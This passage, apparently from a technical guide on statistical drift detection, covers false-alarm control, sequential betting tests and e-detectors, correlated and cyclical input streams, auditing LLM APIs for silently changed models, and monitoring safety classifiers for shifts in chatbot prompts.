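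They propose measuring the size of the change without reference to the number of customers. For each bin, they divide the change in its share by √(q_i · (1 − q_i)), the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable with share q_i, then average the results over the bins, weighting each by q_i. A change from 50% to 50.5% scores 0.01, and they recommend acting above 0.1. With ten equal bins, that threshold tolerates a shift of up to 15% of customers between bins. But the measure doesn't allow for noise. In batches of 50 with ten equal bins, it averages about 0.11 when nothing has changed, so on its own it produces chance alarms in small batches, as PSI does.

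Potgieter and colleagues use a test that allows for both noise and a tolerated amount of change. Their null hypothesis is that no bin's share has moved by more than δ, rather than the usual hypothesis that nothing has moved. The statistic is the sum of (p_i − q_i)² / q_i, and its largest plausible value under the null hypothesis follows from the worst case, in which half the bins have gained δ and the other half have lost it. For ten equal bins, a tolerance of half a percentage point and a million scores, the 5% threshold is about 0.0027, compared with 0.000017 for a test of exact equality. Almost all of the new threshold comes from the tolerance rather than from chance.

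Adding a second tolerance, twice as large in the examples, gives the traffic-light scheme that banks already use. The result is red if the statistic is higher than 95% of the values a shift of δ would produce, green if it is lower than 90% of the values a shift of 2δ would produce, and amber otherwise.

They recommend setting δ to a fraction of the standard error of a bin's share, which undoes part of the benefit because δ then shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 customers in 20 equal bins, δ is 0.15 percentage points, or about 15 customers in a bin of 500. For a million customers, it would be 0.015 points, and the test would again react to trivial changes. An operator with a large stream should base δ on the size of change that matters to the business and keep it fixed.

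### Thresholds from simulated streams

Formulas for thresholds exist only for some statistics, and many of them fail in small samples. An operator can instead simulate streams in which nothing changes and see how large the statistic becomes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a recipe that works for any measure computed from bin shares:

1. Draw a random sample of the same size as the recent window from the reference shares.
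2. Compute the statistic for that sample.
3. Repeat this b times and sort the results from smallest to largest.
4. For a 5% level, take the value 95% of the way up the sorted list as the threshold.

The share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one is its p-value.

The threshold is an estimate, and it is noisy when there are few simulations. With 100 simulations, a 5% threshold is the 95th of the 100 sorted values, so it depends on where a few extreme results happen to fall. The table gives the range that will contain the real rate of chance alarms 95% of the time, if the simulated streams are realistic.

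| Number of simulations | Real rate when the target is 5% | Real rate when the target is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% to 11.3% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% to 6.5% | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

An operator who calibrates once with 100 simulations may therefore get twice the intended false alarm rate for as long as the detector is in service. Stricter levels need more simulations, because fewer of the simulated values fall near the threshold. CDBD, the batch-divergence detector from the previous section, sets its threshold one standard deviation above the mean, estimating both from only five batches. If the divergences follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of five values can easily be a third of the true one or 1.7 times as large. Averaged over errors in both estimates, a stable batch exceeds the threshold about 21% of the time, compared with 16% if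 the mean and standard deviation were known exactly.

The simulation recipe can also leave out part of the noise, because it treats the reference shares as exact. That is reasonable when the reference is a large development sample, but the insurer's reference window has only 2,000 scores. Simulating recent windows from those shares gives a 5% threshold of about 0.0085 for a ten-bin PSI. The correct threshold is 0.017, because the reference window varies by chance as much as the recent one does. The lower threshold would raise chance alarms about 49% of the time. These alarms would also come in runs, since an unusual reference window differs from every later window in the same way. To get the correct threshold, the insurer can redraw both windows in every simulation or shuffle the pooled scores as in the KS example.

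### Language models that answer differently each time

An ordinary classifier gives the same score whenever it processes the same input. A language model may not. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random according to the probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the model's raw score for token i and T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. If a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, two attempts will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. An operator who runs 100 such questions twice and counts changed answers will find about 42, although the model is the same.

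How much noise this adds to a drift statistic depends on how the operator collects the answers. If the model classifies each new input once, the standard error formula from the start of this section already covers the randomness, because each predicted class is a single random draw, whether the randomness comes from the input, the model or both. If the operator repeats a fixed set of test prompts, all of the noise comes from the model. Ten answers to each of 20 prompts are then a good measure of how the model treats those prompts, but they count as only 20 inputs for any conclusion about the whole stream.

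The statistics still vary when random sampling is turned off. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the log probabilities of possible next tokens fluctuated around their averages. One cause is that servers process requests in groups, and the other requests in a group slightly affect the arithmetic. Another is that successive requests may reach different hardware. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over several requests and compare two averages with a permutation test, which shuffles the data to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

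They used this approach to track 189 commercial endpoints (addresses through which customers reach a model) every hour for more than four months. Nobody outside the companies knew when a model had really changed, so the researchers set a strict rule. They reported a change only if the difference between two consecutive windows of 24 requests was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above a fixed minimum size. The first condition reduces false alarms from endpoints that are always noisy, and the second excludes real but tiny shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, but no provider confirmed any of them, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

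At a temperature near zero, a model almost always picks its top-scoring token, so most prompts give the same answer every time. The exceptions are prompts where the top two tokens are almost tied. An operator who treated any changed answer at temperature zero as drift would get false alarms from these prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls them border inputs and shows that they are also the most sensitive to small changes in a model. The paper measures detectability as the ratio of a change's effect on the output probabilities to the noise from random sampling. As the temperature approaches zero, this ratio falls to zero for prompts with a clear top token and grows without limit for exact ties, for almost any kind of change to the model. The paper's detector sends each candidate prompt three times, keeps those that produce more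 than one answer, and then compares their answers over time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for whole passages of text. Customers often reach a model through another company, which may have altered it to save money, for instance by storing its numbers with less precision. The test collects several answers to each prompt from the company and several from a trusted copy of the model. It then computes an MMD:

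MMD = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the company's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where their tokens match. If the model hasn't changed, random sampling makes answers differ as much within each set as between the sets, so the within-set and between-set terms cancel on average. Gao and colleagues draw both sets from the trusted copy 1,000 times to measure how far the result strays from zero by chance.

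With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against reduced precision and hidden watermarks at the 5% level. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Gao and colleagues accepted both a full-precision and a half-precision version of each model as legitimate, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both. This keeps the false alarm rate within the chosen level for either version, but makes real alterations harder to detect. The size of the MMD was only moderately related to harm, explaining about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints on a set of programming tasks.

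*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. It cautions that finding no difference does not prove that a service is honest, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

Shorter answers make such tests cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a model choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models consistently pick some options more often than others, and these options differ between models. The test asks each of five questions 50 times, uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the official service, and combines the five p-values into one.

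Across 16 current models, audits of the genuine model gave average p-values between about 0.5 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected when nothing has changed. When another model supplied the answers, the average was usually between 0.001 and 0.0001. For the four models that Miao and colleagues studied more closely, the test was right in more than 99.5% of cases. The genuine model made up only one sixteenth of that score, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

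Miao and colleagues then kept the same model and tried 26 variations of its settings, including a neutral opening instruction, a shorter answer limit and a request for lower-case replies. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test accepted at least 69% of audits under every minor variation. For DeepSeek Flash, it rejected 99% to 100% of audits under moderate variations, such as the request for lower-case replies. These rejections reflect a real change in the distribution, so asking each question more often would not prevent them.

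## Why does repeated checking multiply false alarms?

A significance level sets the false alarm rate for one test, but a monitor keeps testing for as long as the model is in service. If the insurer runs one independent test a day at a level of 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. A team that tests 14 features a day, the number in Singh's census data, runs 420 tests in those 30 days and can expect about 21 false alarms. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that even a single statistic tested daily for a year is almost certain to produce a false alarm.

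Farran measured the effect by running seven detectors from river, a software library for data streams, on a model's errors in 10,000 simulated streams. Nothing changed in the first 2,500 observations of each stream, and the detectors used their default settings. KSWIN, which repeats a KS test on a sliding window, raised an alarm before the change in 97% of the streams, and Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, did so in 99.6%. ADWIN, which adjusts the length of its window, did so in only 0.9%. These detectors need labels, but tests on scores accumulate chance alarms in the same way. False alarm rates at the default settings also vary between streams. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran Page–Hinkley on a classifier's mistakes and found false alarms in only about 13% of runs.

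### Average run length

The average run length (ARL) is the mean time until a detector raises a chance alarm in a stream that never changes. For independent tests at level a, it is 1/a tests. A daily test at level 0.05 has an ARL of 20 days, and running the same test hourly cuts the ARL to 20 hours. An operator who can investigate one chance alarm a year can set a target ARL of 365 days without first deciding how often to test. The ARL also suits detectors such as CUSUM, which update a running sum and have no separate tests to count.

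Individual runs can be much shorter or longer than the average run length (ARL). With a constant alarm rate and an ARL of 365 days, half of all first alarms come before day 253, and about 8% come in the first month. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, simulated 100,000 unchanged streams with a detector designed for an ARL of at least a million observations. The mean run length was 1.125 million observations, but the median was 781,000, and a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000.

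Two detectors with the same ARL can also differ in when they tend to raise false alarms. A detector with a sliding window of W observations usually raises no alarm until the window is full, a disproportionate number over the next W observations, and few after that (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021, *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*). Detectors that accumulate evidence indefinitely tend to raise more of their false alarms late in the stream.

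### Stricter levels for more tests

The Bonferroni correction, which earlier sections applied to several tests run at once, also works for tests repeated over time. An operator who plans 30 tests and accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm runs each test at a significance level of 0.05/30. This stricter threshold reduces each test's power to detect real change. Suppose a larger insurer uses the chi-squared test to compare the share of claims flagged as fraud in each day's 2,000 new claims with the share in a reference window of 2,000. The true share rises from 8% to 10.5% and stays there.

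| Tests planned | Level per test | Difference that sets off an alarm | Chance of catching the rise on a given day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.8 points | 78% | 1.3 days |
| 30 | 0.17% | 2.9 points | 34% | 3 days |
| 420 | 0.012% | 3.5 points | 13% | 8 days |

The waits are calculated as if the days were independent. The insurer can restore the 78% power by using windows about twice as large for 30 tests and almost three times as large for 420, so the data needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests.

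The correction also requires the operator to fix the number of tests in advance. For an open-ended stream, the operator can instead divide the 5% unequally, for instance by giving day t the fraction 1/(t(t+1)), since these fractions add up to 1. The level is then 2.5% on day 1 but about one in 2.7 million on day 365, when only a drastic change would set off an alarm.

Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when tests overlap. If the detection window moves forward one claim at a time, consecutive windows share 1,999 of their 2,000 scores and give nearly the same result, yet the correction counts each as a separate test.

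### Thresholds for a whole stream

An operator can allow for overlap by applying the simulation recipe from the previous section to whole streams. The operator records the highest value the statistic reaches in each unchanged stream and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those values. About 5% of unchanged streams of that length will then raise an alarm at some point. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used this method to monitor four classifiers that detect harmful chatbot prompts. Its threshold was noisy because it was the 97th percentile of the largest KS distances from only 50 unchanged streams.

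The main drawback is that the threshold holds only for the stream length the operator calibrated it for. A stream twice as long gives the detector's statistic more chances to reach a high value, so it needs a higher threshold, which lowers power and delays detection.

Cobb and colleagues remove this limit by aiming for a chosen ARL. They simulate thousands of short streams from the reference data. At each step, they set the threshold so that 1/ARL of the streams that have not yet raised an alarm do so. The threshold stops changing after the first W tests. In their experiments, the actual ARL was within about 1% of the target, while two older methods missed it by 15% to 25%. On tissue scans, with a target of 5,000, the detector ran for 4,949 scans on average before a false alarm. When scans from a new hospital began to arrive, it raised an alarm after 53. At equal ARLs, the new thresholds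 detected changes at least as quickly as the older ones.

### Betting against "no change"

Anytime-valid tests limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole life of a stream, no matter how often the operator checks or when they stop. Many of these tests work like a gambler betting that the data have changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each observation multiplies it by some factor.

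To turn the insurer's scores into bets, let u be the share of the reference distribution that lies below the new score. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its average is 0.5. The wealth after claim t is

W_t = W_{t−1} · (1 + ε_t · (u_t − 0.5))

The stake ε_t lies between −2 and 2. A positive stake wins when the score is higher than usual, and a negative one wins when it is lower. Because the gambler must choose the stake before seeing the score, the average multiplier is exactly 1 as long as nothing has changed. The game is then fair, and no strategy makes money on average. Mathematicians call the wealth in such a game a martingale.

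Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often a lucky streak can occur:

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

Suppose many gamblers play the fair game and each stops on reaching a wealth of 20. Their average wealth can't rise above 1, so at most one in 20 can ever get there. An alarm set to go off at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% probability of ever going off by chance, however long the stream runs.

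Suppose a hailstorm pushes the insurer's scores up and the gambler bets on high scores with ε = 2, so each multiplier is 2u.

| Claim | u | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 4.79 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 6.51 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 10.42 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 12.50 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 22.50 |

The wealth passes 20 at the eighth claim, and the alarm goes off.

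*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) applies this formula to the entropy of an image classifier's output. The method learns the stake from past values, so the stake stays near zero when the images are ordinary and grows when the entropies drift away from the reference distribution. The method also uses these bets to adjust the classifier until its entropies match the reference again.

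### Conformal test martingales

The bets above are fair only if the operator knows the reference distribution. Conformal test martingales do without it by ranking each new score among all the scores so far. Vovk and colleagues compute

p_n = (number of scores below the new one + θ · number equal to it) / n

where the n scores include the new one and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, these p-values are independent and uniform, whatever the distribution of the scores. The gambler can then bet against uniformity as before. Vovk and colleagues divide the capital among three stakes, −1, 0 and 1, and redistribute 1% of it evenly at every step, so that some money is always ready to back the other side.

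In one experiment, models trained to predict the quality of white wines were then given red ones. A test that bets on the signed prediction errors, which requires labels, took its wealth past 100 after a median of 55 to 156 red wines, depending on the model. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 100 by chance is at most 1%.

A gambler who keeps betting on an unchanged data stream slowly goes broke. Vovk and colleagues found a median wealth of 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ after a million observations without a change. If the data then change, the gambler must win back those losses before the alarm can go off.

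### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by adding a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at every step. If L_n is the multiplier at step n and all the gamblers place the same bets, their total wealth is

M_n = L_n · (M_{n−1} + 1)

starting from M_0 = 0. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure from the 1960s. Replacing M_{n−1} + 1 with the larger of M_{n−1} and 1 gives a form of CUSUM that follows only the richest gambler. Shin and colleagues use the name e-detector for any process whose expected value, whenever one stops it, is no larger than the expected time elapsed.

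Raising an alarm when M_n reaches 1/α guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α. The game is fair and the gamblers bring in one unit per step, so when the alarm goes off, they hold on average no more than one unit for each step taken. They also hold at least 1/α, so on average at least 1/α steps must have passed. In *E-detectors*, Shin and colleagues apply the method to the margins by which the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team won or lost its games, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the detector signalled an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

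In the hailstorm example, M_n passes 20 at the sixth claim, two claims sooner than a single gambler's wealth does. But this threshold guarantees an ARL of only 20 claims, and an insurer with 2,000 claims a day might want 100,000, or 50 days. If the wealth kept growing at the same pace, M_n would reach a threshold of 100,000 after about 27 claims.

An operator who wants to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm can give later gamblers smaller starting stakes, so that all the stakes add up to 1. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this stricter guarantee often means a longer delay in detecting a change, and Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

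### What the guarantee costs

Farran's monitor, which uses decreasing stakes, raised false alarms in 3.8% of the unchanged streams, within its 5% limit. It took 77 observations on average to detect an abrupt change, compared with 27 for ADWIN. When the change began in a small part of the input space and then spread, it took 1,919, compared with 115 for ADWIN. ADWIN also raised fewer false alarms on these streams, but that doesn't guarantee a low rate on longer ones. In Oda's experiments, a betting monitor raised no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect changes than repeated testing, which has no valid false-alarm guarantee.

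Leong compared a betting test with the calibrated KS test on 120 streams in which ordinary prompts gave way to unusual ones. When both tests used the same 500 reference scores, the KS test needed 27.5 prompts on average to detect the change and the betting test needed 35.7. An earlier version of the study had found the betting test better at detecting weak shifts, but in that version the KS test had only 100 reference scores.

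Part of the delay comes from the threshold 1/α, which is higher than most betting strategies need because it must hold for all of them. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, simulate unchanged streams and set the threshold from the maximum wealth reached in each. For conformal martingales the simulation is exact, because the p-values of an unchanged stream behave like uniform random numbers. The new threshold keeps the false-alarm rate within α, but only up to a fixed horizon.

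Ding and colleagues also study a gambler who learns how to bet from the p-values seen so far. After a long quiet period, the old p-values dilute the new ones, so the gambler is slow to change strategy. Starting a new gambler at each of T possible times solves this, but dividing the initial stake equally among them can reduce the wealth by a factor of T. If wealth grows as fast as in the hailstorm example, making up that loss for T = 1,000 takes about 18 extra claims.

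### Conditions that practice breaks

Ville's inequality applies only if the bets are fair, and several common shortcuts make them unfair.

The betting test on raw scores needs their true mean, but operators usually have only an estimate. Leong simulated unchanged streams of 500 scores. With the true mean, the test raised false alarms in at most 0.8% of streams. With a mean estimated from 500 scores, the rate was 1.0% to 4.5%, depending on the classifier, and with one estimated from 2,000 scores it was 0.2% to 2.2%. These rates are all below the intended 5%, but the streams were short. An error in the mean has the same effect as a small permanent drift, and a well-chosen bet will eventually profit from it. If the estimate is off by one standard error, which is typical, the wealth can reach the alarm threshold of 20 after roughly six times as many scores as the reference sample contains, or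 about 3,000 for a sample of 500. Bar and colleagues estimate their reference distribution from a held-out sample, so their test has the same weakness.

Many detectors compare every new score with one frozen reference sample, so any quirk of that sample skews all later p-values in the same direction. *Beyond Validity* (2026) explains that p-values from a shared sample are generally dependent, even when the new observations are independent. They are valid on average over all the samples that could have been drawn, but may not be valid for the one in use. Vovk and colleagues avoid this problem by adding each score to the comparison set. After a change, however, the changed scores join the set too, so later ones gradually look normal and the evidence stops growing.

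The guarantee can fail if the p-values depend on one another, even when each one is uniform. *WATCH* (2025), which reweights p-values to allow for covariate shift, gives a counterexample. The first four versions of the paper stated a theorem without the condition that rules out this case.

A sliding-window detector discards old betting losses along with old observations, so each new window gives it another chance to raise a false alarm. Leong's scan martingale runs 50 betting processes at once, starting one at each step and retiring the oldest. Raising the alarm threshold from 1/α to 50/α covers 50 steps, but a stream of thousands of steps contains thousands of these processes. Leong therefore relies on measured false-alarm rates for this detector instead of a proven limit.

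After an alarm, the operator usually sets up a new reference window and resets the wealth to 1. Oda points out that the guarantee covers each of these segments separately, so false alarms accumulate over the years. One remedy is to make the level of the r-th segment proportional to 1/r². For a total of 5%, the levels of the first three segments are 3.0%, 0.76% and 0.34%, and the thresholds rise from 33 to 132 and then 296. An operator who only needs to limit how often false alarms occur does not have to lower the level after each restart. Vovk and colleagues cite a proof that a Shiryaev–Roberts detector with threshold c, restarted after every alarm, raises false alarms at a long-run rate of at most 1/c.

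### Harmless changes still set off alarms

Like the KS test, all of these methods limit only the alarms caused by chance, so they still react to a hailstorm. Suppose the storm raises the average u from 0.50 to 0.52 without changing the classifier's accuracy. A well-chosen stake then earns about 0.24% per claim, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 1,250 claims. An effective betting strategy will eventually detect an even smaller shift if it lasts, but this takes more claims.

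Bar and colleagues' test detected even the mildest brightness change in a standard set of altered images. They warn that a change in the mix of classes could also trigger it and cause their method to adjust a classifier unnecessarily. Farran's monitor can raise an alarm when a model's probabilities become more accurate.

In the wine experiment, the fastest detector used no labels. It bet on the distance from each new wine to the nearest wine in the training data, and it raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines, fewer than any version that used labels. The early alarm was useful because the models did predict red wines worse. If a model had predicted the new wines well, the distances would have been just as unusual and the alarm just as fast, while a test on prediction errors might not have raised one. To limit false alarms of this kind, a test needs a null hypothesis about the model's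 error, such as the one Podkopaev and Ramdas use, and their method requires labels.

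## Why does ordinary variation in the inputs set off alarms?

The thresholds described so far assume that, when nothing is wrong, every score is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Few real streams behave like that. Drivers report crashes in the evening, pipes burst in the first frost, and a car dealer may send an insurer 20 claims in one afternoon. Insurers would consider all of this normal, but a detector whose threshold assumes independent draws will often flag it as drift.

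Inputs to language-model services can vary a lot in normal operation. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found daily and weekly patterns that lasted all year on one platform, even as the mix of models and request types changed. *ServeGen* (2025) attributes many such shifts to a few large customers. In one case, the average request became shorter between midnight and morning because a customer with short requests sent more of them. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.48 billion requests. The busiest 5% of seconds carried about 9.5% of an hour's requests in the steadiest group of models, and up to 18% in the group with the largest peaks. These studies measured traffic, not the models' outputs, but a change in who is sending requests can easily change the outputs too.

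### Scores that resemble their neighbors

Scores that arrive close together are often similar because the same storm, car dealer or fraud ring produced them. Let ρ be the correlation between one score and the next (the lag-one correlation). In the simplest model, called first-order autoregressive or AR(1), each score depends on the past only through the score just before it, so scores k places apart have a correlation of ρ^k. The variance of the average of n scores is then about

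Var = (σ² / n) · (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

where σ² is the variance of a single score. With ρ = 0.5 the last factor is 3, so 500 scores carry as much information about the average as 167 independent ones. A test that assumes independence places its 5% threshold at 1.96 standard errors, but the true standard error is √3 times larger. The threshold is really at 1.13 standard errors, and an unchanged stream exceeds that 26% of the time.

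| Lag-one correlation | Independent scores that 500 are worth | Alarm rate of a nominal 5% test, nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 333 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 167 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 56 | 51% |

Larger windows don't help, because the factor doesn't depend on n. The table applies to tests that compare average scores. The KS test also raises too many alarms on correlated scores, but not at exactly these rates.

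Bursts have the same effect. Suppose the insurer's claims arrive in batches of 20 from car dealers, and two scores from the same batch have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average score grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 2,000 claims give only as much information about the average as 300 or so independent ones, and the nominal 5% test raises a false alarm 45% of the time.

Shuffling the scores to find the threshold does not solve the problem, because it breaks up the runs of similar scores that make the real statistic vary so much. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, tested this on 1,000 unchanged AR(1) sequences, each with 120 observations and a correlation of 0.5. The test searched each sequence for the point with the largest difference between before and after. When single observations were shuffled, it reported a change in 488 sequences.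 This is worse than 26% because searching 73 possible change points gives many chances to find an accidental run.

One remedy is to shuffle blocks of consecutive observations, keeping the order within each block. Song tried several block lengths and measured how often the test detected a real shift of 0.85 standard deviations halfway through the sequence.

| What the test shuffles | False alarms, nothing changed | Real shifts detected |
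|---|---|---|
| Single observations | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| Blocks of 5 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| Blocks of 10 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| Blocks of 15 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| Blocks of 20 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

Longer blocks preserve more of the correlation but leave fewer pieces to shuffle. Suppose the insurer compares three days of scores with three other days and shuffles whole days. There are 20 ways to assign six days to two windows of three, but swapping the windows doesn't change the KS distance, so each distance occurs at least twice. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 10%, and a test at the 5% level can never raise an alarm. With four days in each window, the smallest p-value is 2.9%. Day-long blocks also break up the weekly cycle. To preserve it, the insurer needs week-long blocks, and therefore at least eight weeks of scores.

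Block shuffling is only approximately valid. *DOMIC* (2026), which uses it to detect changes in how variables depend on one another, explains that the test is exact only if the blocks are exchangeable, which short-range correlation does not guarantee. The operator must also choose the block length before looking at the data under test. *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (2019) finds that ordinary shuffling rejects too often on correlated sequences, and proposes a circular version of block shuffling instead.

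Another option is to keep only some of the scores. If consecutive scores have a correlation of 0.5, scores five places apart have a correlation of 0.03, so a test on every fifth score has a false alarm rate of about 6%. But the 100 remaining scores contain as much information as 94 independent ones, compared with 167 for the full 500. A short burst of fraud could also fall mostly among the discarded claims.

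### Daily and weekly cycles

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day, 2,000 of them at night. Its classifier gives a score above 0.5 to 7% of the daytime claims and 12% of the night claims, or 8% overall. The insurer uses a chi-squared test to compare each batch of 2,000 claims with a reference window of 2,000.

If the reference window contains only daytime claims, the expected share is 7%, but the share in the night batch is 12%. X² is then about 29, far above the critical value of 3.84, so the night batch sets off an alarm. If the window contains only night claims, the four daytime batches set off alarms instead. If it covers the whole day, the expected share is 8%. The daytime batches then usually pass, but the night batch still sets off an alarm on about 99% of nights.

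*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies photographs of animals. Its owner does not want alarms all night just because the pictures are dark. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that a detector that raises an alarm at every step of the night also cannot reveal an unexpected change that happens then.

Cobb and Van Looveren note that operators often respond by making the detector less sensitive. To limit night alarms to one night in 20, the insurer would have to raise the threshold from about 1.8 percentage points to 5.6. On most days, the detector would then miss a rise from 7% to 12% in the share of daytime claims above 0.5.

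The insurer could instead make both windows cover whole days, or whole weeks if weekends differ. The cycle then cancels out, but daytime claims dilute any change confined to the night. If the night share rises from 12% to 17%, the share for the whole day rises only from 8% to 9%. A test comparing two full days of 10,000 claims each detects this about 72% of the time, while a test comparing 2,000 night claims with 2,000 earlier night claims detects it about 99% of the time.

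Comparing nights with nights is one way to match the reference data by time. Finer matching requires more tests. Matching by hour of the week needs 168 reference windows, and a weekly round of tests at the 5% level gives about eight chance alarms. Matching by time also requires data from an earlier comparable period. An insurer that launched its classifier in spring, for example, has no earlier winter to compare with its first.

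Matching by time is useful only if the cycle repeats. *Prism* (2025) compared the request rates of individual models on consecutive days, using four sets of records from three services. The correlations were close to zero, so a model's traffic at a given hour was almost no help in predicting its traffic at the same hour the next day. On the worldwide platform that Zhang and colleagues studied, the number of requests had no pronounced daily cycle, although their burstiness did. An operator should therefore check for a cycle in the scores before dividing the reference data by time of day.

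Some conditions recur on no fixed schedule. Oda analyzed a benchmark of insect recordings in which the temperature changed five times, creating six segments. In the first, third and sixth, the class depended on the inputs in nearly the same way. A detector that discards its old reference window after every alarm would treat each return to these conditions as new. It could recognize them if it kept a reference for each past condition.

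A matched reference can hide a change in the cycle itself. If the night's share of claims doubles to 40%, comparing night claims only with earlier night claims won't reveal the shift. The insurer might not want an alarm for that, unless fraudsters have learned that nobody reviews claims at night.

A rolling reference window, which Leong recommends for detectors that run for a long time, can hide slow changes. If the share of scores above 0.5 grows by 0.1 percentage points a week, it rises from 8% to about 13% in a year. A test that compares 2,000 claims from each week with 2,000 from the week before detects only differences of about 1.8 points or more, so it would probably miss the rise. Less frequent tests against a fixed reference from the first month would catch it.

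### Harmless traffic from several sources

Leong's study of four classifiers that detect harmful chatbot prompts includes the clearest measurement of how a mixture of sources affects false alarms. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small, with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters.

The main experiment had 800 runs, combining the four classifiers with five kinds of shifted prompts, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. In each run, the stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The detector kept the first 100 or 200 scores as its reference window and compared them with the most recent 100 or 200. For every run, Leong also applied the detector to a control stream of 500 harmless prompts.

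| Classifier | False alarms on control streams | 95% interval | Shifted streams with the first alarm after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 91.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% | 95.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 5.0% to 12.6% | 92.5% |
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 6.2% to 14.4% | 87.0% |

The KS test raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams, but in 68 of them the alarm came before the change. In 694 runs (86.8%), it raised an alarm after the change and none on the control stream. With windows of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so the alarms were due in part to a change in the mix of classes. The study did not measure whether the classifiers became less accurate.

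A threshold at the 97th percentile should give a false alarm rate of about 3%, but the measured rates differ almost fivefold between classifiers. Each threshold was set from only 50 unchanged streams, and Leong did not test whether the resulting noise explains the spread. The streams were also far from independent, because Leong took the calibration and control streams from the same pool of 1,000 prompts, and one calibration stream contained the same 500 prompts as every control stream. The rates therefore do not show how the detector would behave on new prompts, and the intervals in the table are too narrow.

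These harmless prompts all came from one collection, WildGuardMix. Leong then built a more realistic stream for DeBERTa from five sources: WildGuardMix, OpenAssistant conversations, programming requests, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. All 3,768 prompts in this stream were harmless, but the KS test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

Creative writing prompts were the main cause of the false alarms. DeBERTa wrongly marked 62% of them as unsafe, giving them scores above 0.5. Leong removed every prompt with a score above 0.5 before the test, but the remaining creative prompts still had unusual enough scores to trigger alarms. A deployed detector would also receive prompts like the ones removed, so its false alarm rate could be higher than 23.4%. The filter also reduced programming requests from a planned 15% of the stream to about 2%.

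When Leong recalibrated the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic, the false alarm rate fell to 2.6%. Recalibrating takes little effort, but the new threshold fits only that mixture. If students start sending many more creative prompts during the holidays, the alarms may return. The looser threshold will also miss any harmful change that moves the scores no more than the usual mixing does. Leong got contradictory results for CUSUM, the cumulative sum chart. Its false alarm rate on the mixed traffic rose to nearly 100% in one run but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another.

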